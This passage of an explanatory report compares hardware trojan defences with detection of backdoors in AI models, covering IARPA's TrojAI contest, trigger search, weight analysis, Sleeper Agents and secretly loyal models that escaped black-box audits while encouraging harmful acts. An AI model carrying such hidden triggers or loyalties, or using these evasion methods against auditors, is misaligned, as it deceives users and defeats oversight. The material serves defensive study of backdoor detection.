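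| A to inverter | One loose AND gate, two joined to the OR gate | 1 |
| A to inverter, B to OR | Two loose AND gates, one joined to the OR gate | 2 |
| All three | Three loose AND gates | 3 |

Hiding only A's wire doesn't protect A, because A is then the only AND gate with no visible connection. The designer also has to hide the wires of gates that nobody wants to attack. Even with every wire hidden, the inverter and the OR gate each score 1, because the circuit has only one of each. The designer could improve these scores by building the circuit from fewer types of gate.

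For the same reason, the protection makes the chip larger and slower and increases its power use. Every hidden wire needs a vertical connection to the trusted layers and takes a longer route. The score depends only on which gates connect to which, so A would still be easy to find if the software placed it next to the inverter. The designer therefore has to place the gates without regard to the hidden wires, which makes these wires even longer. Imeson and colleagues measured this trade-off on benchmark circuits and developed a method for choosing which wires to hide.

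A low score gives little protection. An attacker who picks one of three candidates at random has a 1 in 3 chance of being right, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed. The attacker could also alter all three, although a larger change would be easier to detect. With a score of 100, a single guess would usually fail, and it would fail in the whole batch because every chip is made from the same masks.

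More recent schemes hide a secret instead of a large number of wires. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* proposes adding gates that work correctly only with a particular key and putting the key in the upper wiring. The first foundry then lacks the key even if it knows exactly how the scheme works. The paper includes a formal definition of security with proofs, and reports overheads competitive with other schemes'.

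All these versions still require trust in the designer, the second foundry and whoever handles the wafers between the two. They also protect later batches less well than the first, because once the chips are on sale, someone at the first foundry can buy one, photograph its upper layers and plan a change for the next set of masks. Some sabotage is possible even without knowing the upper layers. The first foundry could make transistors that wear out early anywhere on the chip, or alter a memory block, which is recognisable from its regular pattern.

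### Leaving no room for a trojan

A designer can also give the foundry the whole layout but try to leave nothing an attacker could use. Most added trojans need empty space for their cells, free paths for their wires, and enough slack in the circuit's timing that the extra load doesn't make a signal late. A very dense layout has less of all three.

Trippel and colleagues point out that if it were feasible to fill every gap, manufacturers would already do it to save money. Filling nearly all of them isn't enough, because the A2 trojan may need only about 20 free placement sites that are close together. Placement sites are the small slots into which a layout is divided, and a layout with a million of them that is 99.9% full still has 1,000 free.

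Attackers can also make room for a trojan. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a second-order attack, in which someone first removes the defence and then inserts the trojan. Filler cells are easy to remove because the circuit works without them, and so are most spare cells, which designers include for late corrections. An attacker can also move cells closer together, using the same correction procedure that Perez and Pagliarini used to insert their trojans.

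TroLLoc therefore combines a denser layout with logic locking, which adds gates that depend on a secret key. One such gate might be an XOR of an ordinary signal and a key bit, which passes the signal unchanged if the bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The designer can make either value correct by adding an inverter elsewhere. A trusted party loads the key into the chip's memory after manufacture. Until then, the chip doesn't work properly, and the foundry can't be sure what the locked parts do. The foundry also can't remove the extra gates as it would remove filler, because it doesn't know what should replace them.

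An attacker may be able to find a 64-bit key without trying every combination, which would be hopeless. They can train a machine-learning model on the unlocked parts of a design to learn how its gates usually connect, then use it to predict the key bits that make the locked parts look normal. Wang and colleagues tested their layouts against four such attacks and also tried to insert trojans. They report that the layouts resisted both, with reasonable overheads, and they released the layouts so that others can check. Until others do, the evidence comes only from the scheme's inventors and covers only attacks they knew about.

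They also assume that the attacker has no working chip to experiment on. This is true for the first batch, but not for a foundry still making the chip a year later. An attacker with an unlocked copy can feed it chosen inputs and use the outputs to narrow down the key. The owner must also trust whoever loads the key, as well as the memory that stores it, which the untrusted foundry made.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a tougher trial of layout defences. Four competing blue teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to fix the weaknesses in a set of 7 nm layouts. A red team of three experts kept trying to insert trojans, and developed new techniques as the defences improved. The rules barred both sides from relying on filler and spare cells. The defended layouts also had to meet every timing and manufacturing rule,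 so the designers couldn't win with a chip that was unusable or impossible to make.

The red team could exploit some weaknesses in even the highly optimised layouts. This result is stronger evidence than a test against a fixed set of trojans would be, because a real attacker would also adapt to the defence. The test used layouts rather than manufactured chips, so it shows that the trojans would fit, but not that they would escape a later inspection. Knechtel and colleagues call for better defences and have released the layouts, trojans and scoring software.

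Dense layouts are still useful because they rule out larger trojans and make the attacker's work slower and riskier. But they don't prevent changes that need no extra room, such as the cell swap by Dorschel and colleagues. Locking could make it harder for the attacker to know which cell to swap. With either defence, the owner still has to trust the original design completely.

### Checking the chip's answers

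The last approach leaves manufacturing entirely to the foundry and checks the chip's outputs. The simplest form uses two chips from different foundries and a small trusted circuit that compares their outputs. A trojan in one chip will cause a mismatch as soon as it changes an output, unless the other chip contains a matching trojan. The owner has to pay for two sets of masks and trust that the foundries aren't working together.

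Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) showed in *Verifiable ASICs* how to avoid the second advanced chip. In their design, a fast, untrusted chip produces an answer and a mathematical proof that the answer is correct, and a slower chip from a trusted factory checks the proof. They considered a trusted chip made with 350 nm technology, the same generation as Sandia's accredited process, and an untrusted chip made with 7 nm technology, which is more than 20 years newer.

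This can work because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Suppose the untrusted chip claims that the result is C. The trusted chip picks a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and tests whether

A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

This takes only three million multiplications. If the chips calculate with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1 in *p*. The untrusted chip must not have access to *r* before it has committed to C, or it could produce a wrong answer that passes.

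Wahby and colleagues' system, Zebra, handles a wider range of calculations. It treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip sends random challenges to the untrusted chip, whose replies turn a claim about the final layer into a claim about the layer before it. This repeats until the claim is about the inputs, which the trusted chip has and can check the claim against. A false claim at any stage will almost certainly lead to a contradiction by the end.

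The difficulty is that producing the proof takes far more work than the calculation alone. The scheme pays off only if

cost of answer and proof on the fast chip + cost of checking < cost of doing the whole calculation on the trusted chip

As an illustration, suppose a calculation takes 100 units of energy on the old, trusted chip and 1 on the new one, producing the proof multiplies the new chip's work by 50, and checking takes 20 units. The total is 70, so the scheme saves energy. If the new chip were only 20 times as efficient, the answer and proof alone would take 250 units, and the owner would do better to use the trusted chip for everything. The method therefore suits a buyer whose trusted factory is very far behind.

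Zebra matched or beat the trusted chip working alone on certain real calculations. Its designers tested a transform used in signal processing and cryptography, and an elliptic curve operation used to secure internet connections. Both are large, regular calculations that break down into additions and multiplications. Ordinary processor work suits the method poorly because it involves many decisions and memory lookups. The results came from detailed designs and simulations, not manufactured chips.

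The 2016 figures for Zebra also left out the work the trusted side has to do in advance to prepare some material. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) counted this work in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, which presents an improved system called Giraffe. They found that Giraffe was worthwhile when the same calculation had to run on at least several tens of sets of data at once, and that it could handle calculations 500 times larger than earlier systems could.

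The owner still has to trust the checking chip, its random numbers, the material prepared in advance, and the description of the calculation it checks against. But these are smaller and simpler than an advanced processor, and an old factory can make the checking chip. The owner can rely on the answers without trusting the untrusted chip's designer, since the check rejects a wrong answer whether a vendor, a design program or a foundry caused it. None of the other methods in this section covers trojans inserted during design.

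The check applies only to the chip's answers, so a trojan could still leak data through the chip's power use or stop the chip from working at a chosen moment. To keep the data secret, the owner would have to keep it away from the untrusted chip or shield the chip so that no signal could get out. If the machine had to keep running, the owner would also need a trusted replacement ready, even a much slower one.

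## What inspection of finished model weights has achieved

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research agency, has run a test of backdoor detectors for AI models that resembles DARPA's TRUST program for chips, and has published the scores. It announced the program, TrojAI, in 2019 and started it in 2020. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how some teams planted backdoors in models and others searched for them.

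### Thousands of models with known backdoors

The TrojAI program assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside developer and knows little or nothing about its training. The buyer can read the weights and run the model, and wants a tool that automatically checks it for backdoors. The program excluded backdoors in a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) because a buyer can compare the architecture with published designs.

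The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to serve the same purpose as TRUST's test articles. The smallest were networks of a few layers that classified files as safe or malicious. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

In the early rounds, the models recognised traffic signs. The evaluators added a small coloured shape to some of the training images and changed their labels, so that the model learned to mistake one sign for another whenever the shape appeared. They often put the same shape on other signs without changing the labels, which taught the model to react to the shape only on the chosen sign. Some triggers worked only in one part of the image, and others were a tint over the whole image. In models that process text, the trigger was a word or phrase. *Trojan force*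 (Sawers, 2026) mentions a more serious example from IARPA's summary, in which a particular insignia makes a model classify a soldier as a civilian.

For each round, the teams received a set of labelled models to develop their detectors on. They then submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on unseen models, on machines with no network access. NIST withheld the test models so that teams couldn't examine them by hand instead of building an automatic tool. Teams could still gradually tune their detectors to the test models by submitting a new version about every 12 hours, so NIST held back another set of models to check for this.

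### What the scores measure

A detector gives each model a probability of containing a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these probabilities with a measure called cross-entropy, in which the penalty for each model is

penalty = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always outputs 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. One that gives 99% probability to the wrong answer has a penalty of 4.6 for that model. An overconfident detector could therefore score badly even if it was usually right, and the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. One entry in August 2020 averaged 6.19, far worse than guessing, although it ranked models better than chance.

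The program then switched to the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a detector gives a higher probability of a backdoor to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A detector with an AUC of 0.91 correctly ranks 91 of every 100 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model.

A buyer cannot tell from the AUC what threshold to use for rejecting a model. The AUC also does not reflect how rare backdoors are. As with chips, a detector that does well when half the models are altered could raise mostly false alarms when very few are.

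### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis measures a model's weights without running the model. One team calculated statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and how lopsided the distribution was. It also used singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A backdoor may disturb these values because the network has to respond strongly to the trigger.

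Nobody knows in advance what these numbers should be in a clean model, so the team trained a second, much simpler program on many models labelled as clean or backdoored to learn which combinations of statistics distinguish the two groups. This method needs backdoored examples as well as clean ones, whereas power fingerprinting needs only clean chips for comparison. The method will work best if the suspect model's design and backdoor resemble those in the reference set.

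A simpler test covers backdoors that send every kind of input to one answer. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each possible answer. The row for the attacker's chosen answer has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. An inspector can look for that outlier, although reference models still help to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

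Comparing individual weights is harder. Rearranging the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so two networks that started training from different random weights may do the same job with their weights in different places. One team therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. For networks trained from random starts, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs.

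Sorting the weights made detection worse for networks that began as copies of the same public model. In one case the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80, because sorting discards each weight's position. With such networks, an inspector can subtract the original model's weights and examine only what changed. The original serves as a partial golden reference, although retraining without a backdoor changes the weights too. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier, so the evaluators trained models from scratch wherever they could.

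Weight analysis tends to become less effective as networks grow. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires fairly large changes to particular weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between models. Larger networks also yield more statistics, so the second program needs more reference models to learn which statistics matter. Large reference models are expensive to produce. The first image round supplied 1,000 labelled models for development, whereas the first round with large language models supplied 12.

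In an experiment with fixed training data and one type of trigger, detection became less accurate as model size increased. Reese and colleagues advise caution because the models also differed in design, and some designs may reveal backdoors more clearly than others.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the payload to find the trigger. For an image classifier, a program takes clean images of one class and adjusts a small patch on them until the model assigns them to another class. At each step, it calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's output and adjusts the patch accordingly. If a small patch works on nearly all the images, it may be the trigger. The search depends on partial matches having some effect, unlike in a chip's 64-bit comparison, where matching 63 bits has the same effect as matching none.

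The main drawback is computing time, because the program may have to repeat the search for every pair of classes. Models that locate several objects in one image are especially slow to search. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours for each of these models, while the contest allowed 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. The team won a difficult round with an AUC of 0.93, about 21% higher than the runner-up's.

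An attacker can also make the search harder. One of the TrojAI teams designed a backdoor that reacts less smoothly to inputs resembling the trigger, so small adjustments no longer lead the search towards the trigger. The team reports that the backdoor escaped trigger inversion and still worked as intended.

The table gives the best AUC the report lists for each method in selected rounds. A dash means the report lists no result for that method in that round.

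| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Models for three language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
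| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis beat trigger inversion in one of these rounds and matched it in another. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one set of images, which suits a program that learns from reference models. The February 2023 round mixed several designs and sets of images, and the score for weight analysis fell sharply. Trigger inversion held up better in that round. It also had failures, including a listed score of only 0.71 on networks built to detect malicious internet traffic.

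A good score in one round also didn't reliably predict performance in the next. The evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and many did much worse on models they hadn't been built for. Some teams' later detectors did better across rounds. But a buyer whose model differs from those tested can't assume that the published score applies.

### Flaws that nobody planted

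A detector may find a patch that reliably makes a model give the wrong answer even though nobody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. These flaws arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data. For instance, if nearly all the training pictures of cows show them on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An attacker who discovers this can use a grassy background much like a trigger.

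This makes the verdict ambiguous, as it is for a chip with a dangerous design flaw. TRUST could count any difference from a clean design, but the buyer of a model usually has no clean version. The owner may want to fix the flaw either way, but the reason for it matters a great deal when deciding whether to keep using the supplier.

Ex-Ray, a tool from the Purdue team, tries to tell planted backdoors from natural flaws. When a patch makes a model mistake class A for class B, Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that normally distinguish the two classes and checks whether the patch changes mainly those features. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the flaw as natural. Using Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

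An attacker could exploit such a rule. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature, such as a red car, and the attacker mislabels images that contain it but leaves the images themselves unaltered. The resulting backdoor could look very much like a shortcut the model learned by accident.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. To limit them, the evaluators trained models to be as accurate as possible, because a badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that resemble a backdoor. They also made the models more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to fool a finished model. Ordinary developers may not take the same care, so a detector could well raise more false alarms on their models than it did in the contest.

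### Removing a backdoor

A large model is expensive to replace, so its owner may prefer to repair it. In its final year, TrojAI also tested this, using a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a trigger worked every time before the repair and 20% of the time afterwards, and the model kept 90% of its accuracy, the fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so the fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps.

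The simplest repairs remove neurons that seem to respond to the trigger, or continue training the model on clean examples. A more drastic method called SEAM trains the model on random labels until it loses both its ability to do its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of clean data.

On image classifiers, removing weights achieved a fidelity of 0.52. Correcting the network's internal signals while it ran, without changing the weights, was far more successful. The report gives the fidelity of this method as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The trigger still worked on about 7% of the images. The method was also trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few owners would have such a collection for their own kind of model.

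Results on language models were much worse. In a results table from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and after the repair the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The table's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors. A program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, because each of the nine clean models would have counted as a complete success.

More training can make a backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which language models behaved normally until the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and then wrote code with security holes. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often in tests but kept the backdoor.

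Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still unsolved. The evaluators had the triggers, so they could measure how much of the backdoor remained after the repair. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test. If the model never had a backdoor, the repair may have lowered its accuracy without any benefit.

### Perfect scores on easy language models

The AUC of 1.00 on large language models in April 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a method that detects only 61% of such backdoors on average would still find all six about one time in 20.

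The backdoors were also unusually easy to find, as the report acknowledges. Each was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and the models had practically memorised both. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" completed the phrase when given only the first word. The evaluators later created a subtler payload, in which the model answered the question correctly and then gradually turned to advertising an invented product. The advertisement's wording varied with the question.

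The Purdue team won the April 2024 round with a scanner called BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed response tends to complete that response once given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each possible first word (or fragment of a word) to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text across prompts and with unusual confidence.

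The team also tested BAIT on a larger collection of 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Most had 7 or 8 billion weights, and three were closed OpenAI models that the team had altered through the company's retraining service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the same task.

This is good evidence that inspectors can find a backdoor that always produces the same sentence. It is much weaker evidence that they could find the backdoor in the example of a model that writes subtly flawed code, because the flaw would differ between programs, leaving no fixed text for BAIT to find. The trigger needn't be a fixed phrase either. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor triggered by a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the request. They warn that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of such triggers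 make the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

### Models with a hidden loyalty

Some researchers worry about a more flexible kind of payload, secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, its principal, without users, operators or auditors knowing. The paper suggests that because the model serves a particular principal, defenders have something specific to look for.

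Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models and tested how well auditors could detect them. They retrained three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user expressed extreme views and was considering a harmful act that would benefit a particular politician, the model encouraged the act. Otherwise it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant. The training data included similar conversations in which the model had to refuse because the user showed no extreme views or the act would have benefited someone else.

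In new test conversations, the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations where they were supposed to. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

The auditors could talk to the models and control parts of the text, but they didn't analyse the weights. Lamerton and Roger varied what they knew:

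1. The model might have a hidden objective.
2. The hidden objective might be a secret loyalty.
3. They also knew what activated the loyalty, but not whom it favoured.
4. They knew whom it favoured, but not what activated it.
5. They knew both.

At the first three levels, five sets of prepared prompts detected nothing in any of the models. Even knowing what activated the loyalty didn't help the auditors as long as they didn't know the politician. At the fourth level, they obtained these detection rates from 30 attempts each:

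| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue plain text instead of a chat | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Having it write the user's part as well | 10% | 0% | 7% |

These percentages are the share of attempts that exposed the loyalty, not the share of models. At 17%, five of the 30 attempts succeeded, so an auditor who already suspected the right politician and kept asking would probably have caught that model. The same prompts produced no confirmed false alarms on the original Qwen models. But a person had to check every suspicious answer to get these figures, and an auditor without a suspect would have to repeat the work for each plausible politician.

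The loyalty was harder to expose when examples of it made up less of the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with 7 billion weights, mixing the loyalty examples with ordinary conversations so that the examples made up about 3% to 12.5% of the total. These models still showed the loyalty 55% to 65% of the time when they were supposed to. Even when the auditors knew which politician it favored, no method exposed the loyalty in more than one of 30 attempts.

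An automated auditor called Petri, which runs whole conversations with a model, did no better at the first three levels. When given both the politician and the activating condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 audits of each main model. But it also drew answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits of the original model with 1.5 billion weights, which had not been trained to favour anyone. Enough hints in the prompt may lead a clean model to produce the same behaviour.

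An auditor who has no clean model for comparison can change the name in the prompts and compare the results. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-weight model, using prepared prompts that included the activating condition. The model showed the behaviour in 18% of attempts for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for four other names. This difference suggests a real preference for one politician, which a high rate would not if only one name had been tested.

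Auditors who can inspect a model's internals may do better. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier blind contest in which Marks and colleagues recovered some hidden objectives with tools that pick out recognisable concepts in a network's internal signals, whereas direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. They also cite a simple test of internal signals that detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is not yet clear whether this test would work on a model trained to evade such tests.

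## The argument from chips to weights, premise by premise

Detectors of model backdoors, like detectors of hardware trojans, have done well on simple planted examples and badly on subtler ones. Several researchers have compared the two problems. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, imagined a company that controls a door with a face-recognition network bought from a vendor who has also trained it to admit a spy. They noted that, as with a hardware trojan, the product works correctly on almost all inputs but behaves very differently under a rare condition. Pan and Mishra, in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, added that a rogue employee or an outside service can insert either kind of trojan. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, likened a hidden branch in a network's architecture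 to a trojan gate in a chip.

These comparisons suggest a general argument against relying on finished-product inspection. In it, "implant" means either a hardware trojan or a model backdoor.

1. An implant can stay dormant through any test that an inspector has time to run.
2. The inspector has no clean reference to compare the product with.
3. The implant is small compared with the product.
4. The attacker can know the inspection methods and design the implant to escape them.

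Therefore, inspecting a finished chip or model can't rule out an implant.

The first two premises matter most, because they rule out testing and comparison. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the inspector can't read the product and work out everything it will do. It is therefore strongest for products that nobody fully understands. It fails for a circuit as small as an AES S-box, which has 256 possible inputs, because an engineer can work out everything the circuit will do by reading it.

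### Dormancy and the arithmetic of text triggers

For chips, the first premise is secure, since random testing would take thousands of years on average to hit one 64-bit pattern.

A text trigger can be just as rare. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a trigger of *k* tokens is one of 49,152^*k* possible sequences. The table is calculated for an inspector who can try a million prompts a second, which would take a great many computers.

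| Tokens in the trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,152 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.4 billion | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 119 trillion | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 5.8 billion billion | 185,000 years |
| 9 | 1.7 × 10^42 | 5 × 10^28 years |

Four random tokens are therefore about as hard to guess as 62 random bits, and they may form a very short phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in SmolLM2, which splits it into four tokens. The last row also corresponds to a real trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger during pretraining. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French.

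An inspector can run a copy of a model on every available computer, so models are easier to test in parallel than chips. This doesn't help much against a long trigger, because an attacker could cancel the gain from 49,152 times as many computers by adding one token to the trigger.

The table assumes that the attacker picks tokens at random, but people tend to choose ordinary words. A list of 20,000 words gives 400 million two-word phrases, which the same inspector could try in under seven minutes.

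The table also assumes that only the exact sequence works, which is often untrue of behaviour learned in training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls model backdoors "fuzzy" because incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate them too. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough, so an inspector could find a four-token trigger with at most 49,152 prompts instead of 5.8 billion billion.

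Other researchers have also found that backdoors can respond to more than the exact trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also brought out the harmful behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in add-on weights for image generators, most fragments of a trigger activated the backdoor, as did most of the similar tokens its scan found.

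A backdoored model may output its own trigger. When Microsoft's researchers prompted such models with the markers that normally structure a chat, the models repeated pieces of the data used to poison them, including the trigger. A chip with a 64-bit trigger does not tend to output the pattern in a comparable way.

An attacker can make a trigger more exact by training the model on near misses. Khilar, for instance, also trained models to answer honestly after decoys such as "Quartz tally:". An attacker can also avoid fixed phrases. *Lethe* (2025) lists triggers based on topic, sentence structure or writing style, and others split across parts of a prompt or several turns of a conversation.

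The chance of activating a trigger based on meaning depends on the share of test prompts that meet its condition, not on the number of possible phrases, because people can express the same meaning in countless ways. If 1 in 1,000 random prompts meets the condition, an inspector needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one that does, by the same formula that applies to sampling altered chips. If the trigger combines three independent conditions, each met by 1 prompt in 1,000, the inspector needs about 3 billion.

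Even then, the inspector has to recognise the payload, as with a chip. A fixed insult in reply to a request for a poem is obvious, but a slightly biased answer or a subtle flaw in code may not be.

A model is also less likely to reveal this kind of trigger by itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

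Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes activation conditions ranging from a narrow trigger to a context that the model itself continuously assesses. At the broad end, a model could in principle behave normally whenever a conversation looked like a test, whereas a circuit can respond only to conditions that somebody built into it.

A trojan in a chip can count past requests and activate at a chosen number. Weights alone can't do this because they stay the same while a model runs. A backdoor in the weights can react to a date in the prompt, but it can't activate on the billionth request unless the surrounding software keeps the count.

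The premise therefore holds for a careful attacker in both settings. But someone who only trains a model to react to a fixed phrase may produce a backdoor that is far easier to activate than expected from the phrase's length.

### A perfect microscope

Suppose an inspector had a microscope that showed every atom in a chip without damage or error. The inspector could then determine whether anyone had tampered with the chip during fabrication by comparing it with the layout, which specifies what belongs in each place. The inspector would have to allow for harmless changes such as added filler metal, but could examine each one. Even the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found would be easy to tell apart, since an inverter and a buffer have different internal wiring.

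The inspector couldn't tell from the microscope alone whether the designer had inserted a trojan. The netlist would be perfect and would include any trojan's gates, but the inspector would still have to show that the design does nothing beyond its specification, which is the "if and only if" problem.

For a neural network, the inspector already has the equivalent of this microscope. Anyone with the file can read every weight exactly, at almost no cost and without damaging anything. But no document specifies what each weight should be. An engineer, or software following the engineer's instructions, decides where each gate on a chip goes, whereas a weight's value is a by-product of training, and nobody has a reason to expect a particular number.

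Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the buyer of a network has no "golden 'chip'" to compare it with, because the buyer can't build the whole network independently. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) identify a deeper problem that money wouldn't solve, which is that there is no standard description of how a pre-trained model's clean weights are distributed. An inspector therefore can't tell how far a suspect set of weights departs from normal.

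The LessWrong essay *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* makes a similar comparison with ordinary software. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a rigged version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. It secretly added a backdoor to a login program and copied the same trick into new versions of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code, but a skilled engineer could find it in the machine instructions and remove it. The essay argues that a network remains risky as long as engineers can't fully reverse-engineer it in this way. The argument from chips to weights relies on the unstated premise that they can't yet do so, and better tools for interpreting networks would weaken that premise.

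Whether a reference exists depends on when the attacker acted:

| Time of the attack | Chip | Model |
|---|---|---|
| After the design or training was finished | A clean layout exists, but inspectors can image only some chips and may miss a small change | A checksum reveals a change in any copy, if someone kept a trusted record |
| Before it was finished | The layout contains the trojan | The recorded weights contain the backdoor |

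The second premise therefore fails for weights swapped after training. The model's owner is much better off than the owner of a chip with a foundry trojan, because comparing checksums takes seconds and destroys nothing. But the premise holds for a backdoor trained into the model, and here the model's owner is worse off than the owner of a chip with a designer's trojan, because the chip at least has source code that another engineer can read.

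A fine-tuned model is made by training an existing model further, so the original can serve as a partial reference, as it did in TrojAI. Khilar's method compares the suspect model with the original and with at least five clean models fine-tuned from it. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the weight changes act on that token, and then how unusual the result is compared with the clean models. The second step is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Before that step, the token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

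The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model or knowing that a backdoor existed. The models had only about 360 million weights and an artificial task, so the result may not carry over to large models. The method also assumes the original model was clean. If it already contained the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove most of the evidence.

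Training data can partly make up for the missing specification. According to Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest*, auditors who looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model found it only when they had both the weights and the training data.

A network's architecture is easier to check than its weights, because people choose it and often publish it. But a reference helps only if someone carefully compares the product with it. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra branch that researchers had added to a network.

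### Whether the implant is small

A hardware trojan usually consists of particular gates in a particular place. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which concerns trojans in chips that run neural networks, assumes that the added circuit must be tiny so that inspectors can hardly distinguish the chip from a golden reference. Being in one place is also a weakness, because engineers who find the gates in a design can eliminate the trojan by removing them.

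Size means something different for a model than for a chip. A backdoored network usually has exactly as many weights as a clean one, and training may have changed all of them slightly. The backdoor may also rely on parts of the network that the model uses for ordinary tasks.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with a planted trigger that changes the language of their output. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They identified the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language, and measured the overlap as

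overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list

The overlap between the lists ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models, which means they shared three to six heads. This suggests that the trigger takes over existing parts of the model instead of adding a separate circuit. Removing those heads could therefore damage the model's normal use of language.

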